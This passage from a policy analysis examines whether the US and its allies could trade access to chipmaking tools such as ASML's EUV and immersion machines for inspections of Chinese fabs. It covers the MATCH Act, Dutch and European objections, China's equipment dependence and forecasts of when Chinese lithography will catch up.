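China and the United States plainly expect future conflict with each other. Even between such adversaries, Drezner predicts moderate concessions when sanctions would hurt the target much more than the sender, which is better for the proponents than the critics' argument suggests. EUV machines are the most likely to meet that condition, because China has no other supplier and ASML has other customers. The difference in harm is smaller for immersion machines, because China buys so many that a cut-off would hurt the Dutch as well.

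Allowing foreign inspectors in every advanced fab would probably not count as a moderate concession. The state making it would also be a great power, and Drezner's slides describe great powers as the most able and willing to resist sanctions. Drezner thinks denial rarely works, but he makes a partial exception for high-technology military goods with a single supplier. This suggests that a government may be able to keep such goods from a rival, but not that the rival will offer anything to get them.

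Outsiders cannot easily judge how Beijing would weigh such a concession, and the theories above all come from Western scholars. Lamb (2022), a column on the website of China's state broadcaster, CGTN, responded to Sullivan's speech and attributed a Cold War mentality to the American national security strategy, which fits the expectation of lasting conflict. But Keith Lamb is an Oxford-trained commentator, and CGTN noted that the views were not necessarily its own, so the column is poor evidence of what Chinese officials would accept.

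The proponents' best answer to Drezner is reciprocal inspection. If American fabs admitted Chinese inspectors on the same terms, both countries would be making concessions, and China could present the arrangement at home as an agreement between equals. Barnett wants verification to be mutual and suggests that the two governments start smaller, by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their developers' systems can do. He thinks this would build the trust that a later inspection regime would need.

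Equal inspection terms would be harder to arrange for fabs than for data centres. TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, so a Chinese right to inspect them would raise the question of who governs the island. Inspectors could also learn more from more advanced fabs, so American and Taiwanese companies would object to showing their processes to engineers from China, the country trying hardest to catch up.

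If China opened its fabs mainly because the United States had opened its own, the offer of tools would have done little to win its consent. A purely reciprocal deal doesn't become less attractive as China builds its own tools, so the deadline would then depend on the need for a reliable baseline.

### What is left to threaten or to offer

The Dutch already bar EUV sales to China, so the allies can no longer threaten to stop them. Critics conclude that the allies have already used their strongest threat. Schelling gives the proponents a partial answer. He observed that pressure to make a target act often has to begin before the target acts and continue until it does, whereas a deterrent threat may never have to be carried out. On that view, the EUV ban could still serve as pressure if the allies said what would end it, although this would require the kind of promise that Pauly finds hard to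 believe.

The allies can still threaten to cut off what China is allowed to buy, including tools for older chips, spare parts and some servicing. An advantage of this threat is that the allies could keep their side of the bargain by leaving their current export rules in place. But the threat also gives China time to prepare. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023, as the Dutch negotiated and then phased in their restrictions. Dylan cites reports that ASML shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. A fab can stockpile machines and some parts, but not servicing by ASML's engineers.

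Dylan mainly examines whether ASML gave the Dutch leverage over Washington, and concludes that it gave them very little. None of the former American officials interviewed named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher measures. Dylan infers that a country can use a chokepoint only if the other side can't easily replace the goods, would lose more than the seller from a cut-off, and can't retaliate more than the seller can bear. With EUV machines, the allies meet the first condition against China and probably the second. Whether they meet the third depends on what China could withhold in return.

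An offer to sell EUV machines differs from a threat because Chinese fabs have never had them for mass production, so they would gain a new capability as well as the end of a restriction. But Pauly doubts that rewards remove suspicion. One side would also have to act first. If China admitted inspectors before the machines arrived, it would have shown its fabs to a rival that might not deliver. If ASML delivered first, China could keep the machine and send the inspectors home.

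A single lithography machine can't be split into small instalments, but ASML could make each service visit and software update after delivery depend on continued access for inspectors. This would give the allies some leverage over China for as long as Chinese engineers couldn't maintain the machine themselves.

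## The case for withholding the tools, and the allied objections

The strongest advocates of withholding chipmaking tools from China agree with the closing-window argument that time is limited. In *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie wrote that the United States had a "narrow window to lock in its advantage" in these tools. Proponents of trading would sell the tools while China still wants them, whereas Egan and Nie would stop selling so that the allies are as far ahead as possible when Chinese substitutes arrive. They don't discuss chip inspections, but their reasoning implies that a lead in computing power is worth more than anything inspectors could learn.

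### What the lead is for

Egan and Nie first argue for withholding chipmaking machines because the machines keep producing chips, whereas smuggled AI chips help China only briefly before they wear out or go out of date within a few years. Belfield used the same difference to argue that chips are the better thing to trade.

CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), which they wrote with Autumn Dorsey, argues that older machines matter because China can narrow the gap by running large numbers of weaker chips. That wastes electricity, but China is adding energy sources ten times faster than the United States. The three authors fear that China would then have enough computing power to train and run large AI systems, and would undercut American chipmakers abroad. They want to end sales of immersion machines to all of China and stop ASML from servicing the ones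 already there.

The paper predicts that a servicing ban would significantly degrade China's immersion machines within a year. This estimate relies on one expert's account of how often the machines need maintenance, and Khan thought the decline could take years. If Khan is closer to the truth, a ban would slow China later and by less. The paper also acknowledges that allied toolmakers would lose sales, while American chip and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition.

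Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute want officials to judge a lithography machine by measurable properties, such as its aperture and how accurately it places one layer on another, rather than by what the buyer promises to make with it. They would add a countrywide presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Buyers might still import a machine in pieces, but Fedasiuk and Torres argue that assembling one is far harder than buying it whole.

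They estimate China's capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's. They want to keep it small so that other countries build their AI on American chips, which the US government promotes through its American AI Exports Program. They also hope to preserve "technological leverage over China", though they don't say what Washington should use it to get.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas describes a larger ambition. He writes that strategic planners expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, to "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". Export controls serve that ambition by holding China back while the United States builds more.

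Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, of which 2.7 million were Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market. He argued that a country needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the leader, so national totals are the wrong measure. The largest American training cluster he cited had about 100,000 chips, and he expected the next ones to have 300,000 to 500,000. Clusters of those sizes would use 2 to 11 percent of China's total, so a three-to-one lead would not stop China from keeping up. China's shortage would start to decide the race only when a single model requires millions of chips, which he expected by 2030 on current trends.

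The value of withholding the tools therefore depends on timing. Harithas estimates that the lead pays off around the end of the decade. Nie, Dorsey and Egan cite 2030 as the earliest that China's prototype EUV machine could be commercially viable. If AGI arrives after chips become the limiting factor but before Chinese tools mature, the United States gets what it wanted. If Chinese tools mature first, the allies' tools will have lost their value without being used to secure inspections.

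The value of a lead also depends on the source of the danger. A lead protects the United States from a China with better AI, but it does not protect anyone from an American system that its developers cannot control, which is what Barnett and his colleagues fear most. For them, extra time is useful only if the leader uses it to slow down or make its systems safe, and none of these think-tank papers proposes that.

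Harithas also expects China to hide its capacity, for example by placing computing clusters at aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use looks normal. He thinks Washington may learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. A proponent of trading could use this against him, since a government that cannot see what its rival has built does not know how large its own lead is.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

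Congress has come much closer to adopting this approach than any government has to proposing a trade. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April with ten cosponsors from both parties. Three weeks later he offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which gave allies more time and softened some of the rules.

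| | As introduced | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales to covered fabs | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Immersion DUV machines | All models, by name | Through existing export-control categories |
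| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Both versions require officials to treat any tool as a chokepoint, and restrict it countrywide, if neither China nor another "country of concern" makes an equivalent in high volume. The committee version has officials repeat this review every year. The United States would therefore withhold a tool outside the bill's fixed minimum list while China might still give something for it, and release it once China could mass-produce an equivalent and no longer needed it.

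The bill covers any fab in China that makes advanced chips, except plants that foreign companies already run there. It also covers SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, which would lose access to foreign components for their machines. The original version also covered Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and firms with joint ventures or similar ties to the listed companies. Lawmakers wanted to restrict whole companies because a company might buy a tool for an older plant and then move it to an advanced one (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). Khan had considered the same risk in 2021 and suggested that exporters could require inspections, but the bill's sponsors chose a ban.

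Servicing covers nearly everything an engineer might do, in person or remotely, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The committee version allows licenses for this work. But spare parts sent to a covered fab fall under the stricter presumption of denial, so an engineer licensed to repair a machine could lack the part it needs.

The bill's deadline is counted from the day the president signs it into law. American officials list the tools and fabs and ask allied governments to adopt equivalent controls. At the deadline, they must either certify to Congress that every supplier country has done so or name those that have not. The Commerce Department must then apply American controls to tools from the countries named. It can do this through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made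 abroad with American technology, or by restricting the American components inside the tools. The bill covers foreign products with any controlled American content, including ASML's machines.

An ally can become exempt from these controls by adopting its own. If American officials determine that the ally has since weakened its controls, the committee version gives them 60 days to reimpose the American ones.

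### From the committee to the defence bill

A Senate companion, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), followed on 13 April with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Baumgartner's version on 22 April. The vote was 36 to 8, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to "for years to come".

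The bill then stalled. In November its supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Mast and the chairmen of two other House committees called for this on 12 November. The Senate's text for the defence bill kept the shorter deadline of 150 days plus 90. It also let Commerce act only after officials had exhausted diplomacy and found that further delay would harm national security.

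Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then helped the bill's supporters by conceding under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill, which gave its sponsors the last approval they needed from lawmakers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported this from unnamed sources, who also said that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

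As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it. If the final bill keeps the House deadline and the president signs it at the end of the month, allies will have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension.

### What the Dutch, the Europeans and the companies object to

The Dutch government's main objection is about who decides on Dutch exports. By June, two of its ministers had travelled to Washington to lobby against the bill. That month, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as irritated after talks with his American counterpart. In November the government called the bill's reach over Dutch exports unacceptable between partners, in a statement reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). It prefers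 to decide on licences case by case, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026).

Dutch ministers then made the argument to several audiences within about a week. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. The next day Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Before a summit on 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". That quote comes from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute, but it is consistent with what his ministers had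 said elsewhere.

The European Commission sided with the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden also backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report. France's trade minister promised a European response if companies such as ASML suffered. Poland's deputy minister wanted the two sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

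Sefcovic also said that Europe's controls had no leakage. Fedasiuk and Torres complain about sales that were legal, so both sides can be right about the facts. They disagree about whether the law should allow a Chinese fab to buy an older immersion machine that can make AI chips.

Greer, the US Trade Representative, joined the Brussels meeting by video and stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. Sjoerdsma seems to hope that the administration won't use the law, calling implementation "a choice that the administration can make" (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*). But the House version gives the administration little choice, because it orders Commerce to act once the deadline passes. The administration would have more discretion in judging whether Dutch rules have the "same practical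 effect" as American ones.

Japan's position is harder to predict. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that Tokyo Electron, like ASML, can still service tools in Chinese fabs where American toolmakers cannot, so Japan would have business to lose. China is also already putting pressure on Japan. In September it began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 percent from importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking material. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* linked this to the Japanese prime minister's remarks about a conflict over Taiwan. Tokyo might conclude that it has less trade left to protect, or that it shouldn't risk provoking Beijing again.

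ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief has argued that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese rivals. The service revenue at risk is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be lost. Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, complained that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately. American toolmakers have mixed interests. The bill would take away their foreign competitors' freedom to service Chinese fabs, but Applied Materials depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

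The complaint about unequal sacrifice has some support in Washington. Egan and Nie concede that it is hard to ask allied companies to give up revenue from China while American firms sell some advanced AI chips there, and they want Washington to tighten its own chip controls too. They also think that mixed signals from the White House and Congress have made export controls seem negotiable. They consider this a defect, but it is the one encouraging sign for anyone who hopes to trade the controls for inspections.

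### What Washington could promise

An American president who wanted to offer China an EUV machine could not order ASML to ship it, because the sale needs a Dutch licence. The Dutch could not deliver the machine either if Washington objected.

The EUV ban shows how much depends on persuasion. According to Amuse on X, the first machine meant for a Chinese customer had too little American content for Washington to block it under the rules at the time. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the licence lapse. The newsletter presents this as proof that presidential pressure works, but the Dutch made the decision and would also decide whether to start selling.

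A package of Dutch lithography and Japanese etching tools would depend on three governments keeping their word for years. Suppose each has a 95 percent chance of honouring the deal in any year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all three honour it for five years is then 0.95¹⁵, about 46 percent. This number is only an illustration, because governments influence one another. But China would still have to worry about the least reliable of the three.

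The MATCH Act would make an American promise harder still. Amuse on X objects that Congress would be telling foreign leaders in advance which offers the president may accept. That objection is about deals with the Dutch, but it applies at least as strongly to China. Under both House versions, the controls on an ally's exports can end if that ally adopts its own, but neither version names anything China could do to have them lifted. A presumption of denial allows exceptions, so an administration could in theory license a sale to a fab that admitted inspectors. But it would have to certify to Congress each year that it was still reviewing such applications under that presumption.

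Both House versions expire after five years and Congress can amend a law at any time, so ChinaTalk overstates the case when it describes controls written into law as almost immutable. But a law signed this December would last until the end of 2031, just before the period in which Ansari guesses the window will close. Unless Congress amended the law, the United States would be committed to withholding the tools for most of the remaining window.

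Congress could also make relief more believable by writing the conditions for it into law. A president's successor may not keep a promise to lift controls, but would have to respect a condition set by statute. The MATCH Act already has a suitable procedure for allies, in which officials certify compliance, lift the controls, keep monitoring, and reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding that the ally has backed out. If Congress changed the condition from allied export rules to access for inspectors at a named Chinese fab, the procedure would be a fair first draft of the closing-window bargain. The bill also requires an annual list of China's advanced fabs and their owners, which inspectors could use to start a baseline.

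### Whether reluctance to deny means willingness to trade

The Dutch objections give little reason to think the Netherlands would be a natural partner for the closing-window argument, even though the Dutch want to keep selling to China and the argument depends on someone selling. The Dutch have barred EUV sales since 2019 and have tightened their rules on immersion machines twice, so they accept withholding tools when they make the choice themselves. In the present dispute, they are defending their right to choose and ASML's existing trade.

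An inspection requirement could hurt that trade. ASML already sells older immersion machines to China and services them without requiring fabs to admit inspectors under an international agreement. If the Dutch government added that condition, some Chinese buyers would refuse, and ASML would lose sales much as it would under a ban. Conditional sales of EUV machines would instead be new business, because ASML sells none to China. But the Dutch statements in November were about keeping existing trade, and no minister used them to suggest lifting the EUV ban, even with inspections.

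Sefcovic's principle that allies must agree on controls also applies to concessions. A bargain in which Washington and Beijing settled the terms and then told ASML what to deliver would infringe Dutch sovereignty, just as the MATCH Act does.

ASML could also face Chinese penalties if the deal collapsed. IO+ reports that, under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign company can be heavily penalised for breaking a contract to obey another country's sanctions. If China expelled the inspectors and the Dutch government told ASML to stop servicing the fab, Beijing could punish the company for obeying. The agreement would have to exempt such a suspension from the decrees, and ASML would have to trust Beijing to honour the exemption after it had broken the rest of the deal.

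The MATCH Act could make the toolmakers more supportive of inspections. Once they had lost most of their Chinese customers, a conditional licence would let them back into the market. Because the allies would be withholding more, they would also have more to offer, at least until Chinese suppliers filled the gap.

The Dutch preference for case-by-case licensing comes closest to what a trade would require. The Dutch government could attach an inspection condition to a single licence, as Khan proposed, without waiting for a treaty. Under the committee version of the bill, American officials would probably treat such a licence as a weakening of Dutch controls, and would then have 60 days to impose their own.

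## How dependent China still is, and how long that will last

China buys more chipmaking equipment than any other country. It spent a record $49.5 billion in 2024, according to figures from the trade body SEMI cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. CNAS reports that SMIC and other Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment that year from the five largest allied toolmakers. If both figures are right, those five had 77 percent of the Chinese market. Chinese suppliers had less than the remaining 23 percent, because Nikon, Canon and smaller foreign companies also sell there.

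The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. China's semiconductor industry association gives a higher figure of 35 percent of fabs' purchases in 2025, above a government target of 30 percent. The gap may arise because the two figures measure different things. Chinese toolmakers compete on price, so their share would be larger by number of machines than by money spent. The SEMI and CNAS totals fit Bernstein's estimate better, although the comparison is rough because toolmakers' sales can include service.

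### What China still buys abroad

China's dependence varies widely by tool. The figures for etching, measurement and lithography in this table come from the Chinese industry association. The photoresist figure comes from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI.

| Tool or material | Chinese suppliers' share |
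|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% |
| Measurement | 25% |
| Lithography of all kinds | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| Immersion DUV | A few test machines |
| EUV | None |
| Photoresist for DUV | Under 1% |

Khan's prediction that the shared lead would disappear before the lithography monopoly has held up so far. By 2025 Naura, a Beijing toolmaker with a broad range of products, had become the world's fifth-largest equipment company, ahead of KLA. Yet in March 2026 its head joined a co-founder of SMIC and two other executives in calling China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking the state to consolidate the industry, which gave them some reason to sound pessimistic.

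China's most important dependence for AI today is on immersion machines. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that every chip from companies such as Huawei, and every unit of high-bandwidth memory made in China, depends on ASML's immersion machines. Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, estimates that this is less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that about 40 percent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent. David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. If he is right, more immersion machines would let China make more chips, but it would need EUV machines to make better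 chips as well.

Immersion machines also matter beyond AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without more DUV machines. Offering immersion tools, or threatening to withhold them, would therefore affect much more of Chinese industry than Huawei's AI business.

The toolmakers depend on China too. Applied Materials earned $8.5 billion in revenue there in its 2025 financial year, 30 percent of its total. Lam earned $6.2 billion (34 percent) and KLA $4.0 billion (33 percent). These shares were seven to ten percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. China provided 29 percent of ASML's revenue and more than 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's.

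The same report warns that American export statistics miss most of the chipmaking tools that American companies sell to China. Direct shipments of tools from the United States to China fell to about $2 billion in 2025, while the three American companies earned about $19 billion there. The companies now build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese customs recorded $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia that year. A baseline for China's purchases would therefore have to use the companies' own delivery records.

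Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also unofficially required Chinese chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. A fab can meet that quota with Chinese etching and cleaning tools and still buy its lithography machines from ASML. The rule therefore reduces the allies' bargaining power over etching tools much more than over lithography machines.

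### Counting the machines already in China

Writers give very different numbers for the ASML machines in China. The largest, 1,400, comes from a November 2023 interview with Shen Bo, ASML's president for China. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) reports him saying that ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines there by the end of that year, counting from its first delivery in 1988. That total includes metrology machines, which measure wafers but don't print on them, and 35 years of lithography tools, many of them far too crude for AI chips.

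The 600 DUV machines Shen mentioned in that interview were ASML's planned yearly output for the whole world, but a mistranslation led to reports of 600 machines in China. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* later corrected its headline claim.

The smallest estimate is the most relevant to AI. The Hindustan Times reports an estimate of "at least 340 DUV machines", which almost certainly counts only immersion machines. The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants their sale banned, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 of ASML's immersion scanners between 2012 and early 2026, excluding foreign-owned fabs in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, CTS counts 270 of these as the NXT:1980i, which can make 7 nm chips by multi-patterning. Another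 28 are more capable models that now need a Dutch licence, and the rest are older.

Chinese chipmakers bought 179 of their 343 immersion machines in 2024 and 2025, roughly doubling their fleet. They can therefore wait longer for the next machine, which weakens any offer to sell them more. The recent purchases may also explain part of the fall in China's share of ASML's system sales, from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Purchases seem to have picked up since then. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's revenue in the first half of 2026 and 19 percent over the first nine months, which implies roughly 25 percent in the third quarter.

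The count of 343 is an estimate, and nobody can reproduce it from ASML's published accounts. For 2024, it implies that 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales went to China, the same share the American Enterprise Institute assumed, so the two think tanks' figures may not be independent. It is also unclear how many of the machines are running.

### Parts and servicing

Tom's Hardware reports that ASML is still allowed to do basic maintenance on these machines, but not to make upgrades that substantially improve their performance. Its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said that it can service most tools in China but cannot use American spare parts. CNAS argues that only ASML can do the specialised maintenance. If so, control over servicing would give the allies bargaining power through machines they have already sold.

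The power may be weaker than this. Chinese fabs have been using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to modify older ASML machines, to prepare for a servicing ban. Much of the know-how is also already in China. By the end of 2023 ASML expected to employ more than 1,600 people in mainland China, where it had 12 warehouses and logistics centres and a repair centre. A Chinese company could hire some of those people if ASML had to stop work.

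A pseudonymous engineer who claims thirty years in lithography argues in *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) that a servicing ban would destroy the allies' advantage. The engineer expects the ban to hand some 350 scanners, worth more than $25 billion, to Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company now building China's own immersion machines. On this account, its engineers could take the scanners apart and, more importantly, collect the data the machines generate while running. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the fabs that own the scanners can't see it today.

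CNAS expects the opposite. China has few experienced lithography engineers, so assigning them to repair old Dutch machines would leave fewer to develop new Chinese ones. Both predictions could come true, since output might fall in the first year or two as machines went out of adjustment, while Aishengna's knowledge might grow over the next five. Nobody has cut off servicing to a fleet this large, so both predictions rest on expert opinion.

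### Prototypes, first deliveries and volume production

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs in lithography are hard to interpret because a machine can work years before a fab can rely on it. A prototype only has to produce light or print a few chips in a laboratory. The toolmaker then delivers some machines to fabs, which run real wafers through them to find faults. In volume production, the machines print thousands of wafers at a speed and yield acceptable to the fab.

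With EUV, those steps took ASML more than a decade. It shipped demonstration tools from 2006 and a fuller prototype in 2010, then began shipping a machine for volume production in 2017. TSMC used EUV for 5 nm chips in 2020. SMEE, a Shanghai company that has tried to build lithography machines since 2002, had a prototype DUV machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold hardly any since. It did better with simpler machines for chip packaging. AMIES, the company it created to sell those, claimed to have installed 500 by the end of 2025, according to Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*.

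Deliveries of Chinese-made immersion machines have begun. Aishengna, which has absorbed engineering teams from SMEE and the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng, planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 a year. Reuters identified the company in July 2026, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Its single unnamed source said Aishengna was "mass producing" the machine, but that it needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that investors can learn little from a handful of tools about speed, accuracy or reliability over thousands of wafers, and Aishengna has published no figures on any of these.

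Those first machines will go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for trials. Many of the machines' critical parts still come from Japan, and delays there limited the 2026 output to about five. This leaves the allies with some bargaining power over Chinese machines as well as Dutch ones. Supplier-based verification could also partly cover Aishengna for now, because Japanese companies know how many parts they have sold.

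#### How fast the foreign records lose coverage

Suppose that the immersion fleet is 340 machines, that imports stop, and that Aishengna delivers on schedule. By the end of 2027 it will have added 25 machines without a foreign sales record:

25 / (340 + 25) ≈ 7 percent

Foreign records would still list 93 percent of the machines, a good start for a baseline. How quickly that share falls depends mostly on how fast Aishengna can expand. If it kept building 20 machines a year, unrecorded machines would reach a third of the fleet in early 2035. If it built 100 a year from 2028, about three quarters of ASML's present output, they would reach that share by the middle of 2029.

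If imports instead continued at 90 a year through 2027, the fleet would pass 500 machines, less than 5 percent of them Chinese. Continued sales would therefore keep the records more complete but leave many more machines to inspect. In all these cases, counting machines overstates how much production escapes the records, because the first Chinese machines will probably print fewer good wafers than ASML's.

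#### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt light source

China's EUV machine is still at the prototype stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government programme coordinated by Huawei had completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, and they told Reuters that building it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

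The start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a separate Chinese light source in Shanghai in October 2026. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, about 6 percent of that of the 250-watt class of sources ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. Even that comparison probably overstates the Chinese machine's relative output, because ASML measures the light after losses at the collecting mirror. Langdao has not disclosed where it measures, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that it measures at the plasma itself, where the light is strongest.

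Langdao didn't switch the source on at the exhibition, so its figures are only its own claims. It says it needs another three to five years to bring the source to market. ASML and Cymer took about six years to raise their source's power from 11 watts to between 125 and 150, which was still too little for high-volume production. A complete scanner also needs mirrors, moving stages and alignment systems that China's suppliers have barely begun to make. China could use the source sooner to test photoresists and inspect masks, and it needs to develop its own versions of both.

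### Forecasts of when the advantage ends

Beijing aims to produce chips with its EUV prototype by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. A few working chips would be a real achievement and could be enough to meet either date, but China would still want machines from ASML.

South Korean experts interviewed by The Korea Herald in April 2026 expected volume production much later. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University who specialises in EUV, thought a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within the next decade. "This is not a technology you can brute-force your way into," he said, pointing out that Nikon and Canon had dominated lithography for years and never mastered EUV. The experts may be biased, since South Korean chipmakers compete with Chinese ones, but the failures of Nikon and Canon are well documented.

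Past sceptical forecasts have also held up reasonably well. In 2019, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. With about three years left, China has not built one.

The AI Futures Project offers the most explicit forecast, which it bases on ASML's history. One of its methods takes the time the world industry needed to develop a technology and adds it to the year China began. The industry took 30 years to go from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. SMEE began work in 2002, so China would reach the same point in 2032. Counting instead from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991 and SMEE's equivalent in 2011 gives 2038.

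The other method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML one. The forecasters judged that the Yuliangsheng immersion prototype of 2025 was about level with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm eight years after that, and TSMC used immersion for 7 nm production after 11 years. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for China. The forecasters applied both methods to EUV as well.

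| Large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines | From the start of development | From the latest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The forecast was made before the news about Aishengna, which changes it little. The Financial Times compared the Chinese machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which the forecasters date to 2009 and had expected China to match in 2027. If the first deliveries in 2026 count as matching it, and China then repeats ASML's later progress, China would have a 7 nm machine in volume use between 2032 and 2035, about a year earlier than originally forecast.

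The forecasters acknowledge that one company's history is weak evidence, and a follower need not take as long as a pioneer. ASML tried xenon for its EUV light source before settling on tin, and China can go straight to tin. It can also steal designs, recruit ASML's engineers and take Dutch machines apart. China's government has given a fund of about $48 billion an explicit lithography target, whereas ASML's suppliers had to justify each investment commercially. AI systems may also speed up the software and simulation work, though the AI Futures Project considers the size of the speedup very uncertain.

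Other differences suggest slower progress. Chinese suppliers are not world leaders in their fields, as Zeiss and Trumpf were before ASML asked them to work on EUV. SMIC is a less experienced partner than TSMC, and its yields are already low, so its engineers may struggle to tell whether the scanner caused a defect. Export controls on other advanced tools also make it harder to test a new scanner in a realistic production line. Even so, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects fully Chinese DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. But ASML's EUV machines could have been called "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019, so even if he is right, commercial Chinese EUV tools could still be many years away.

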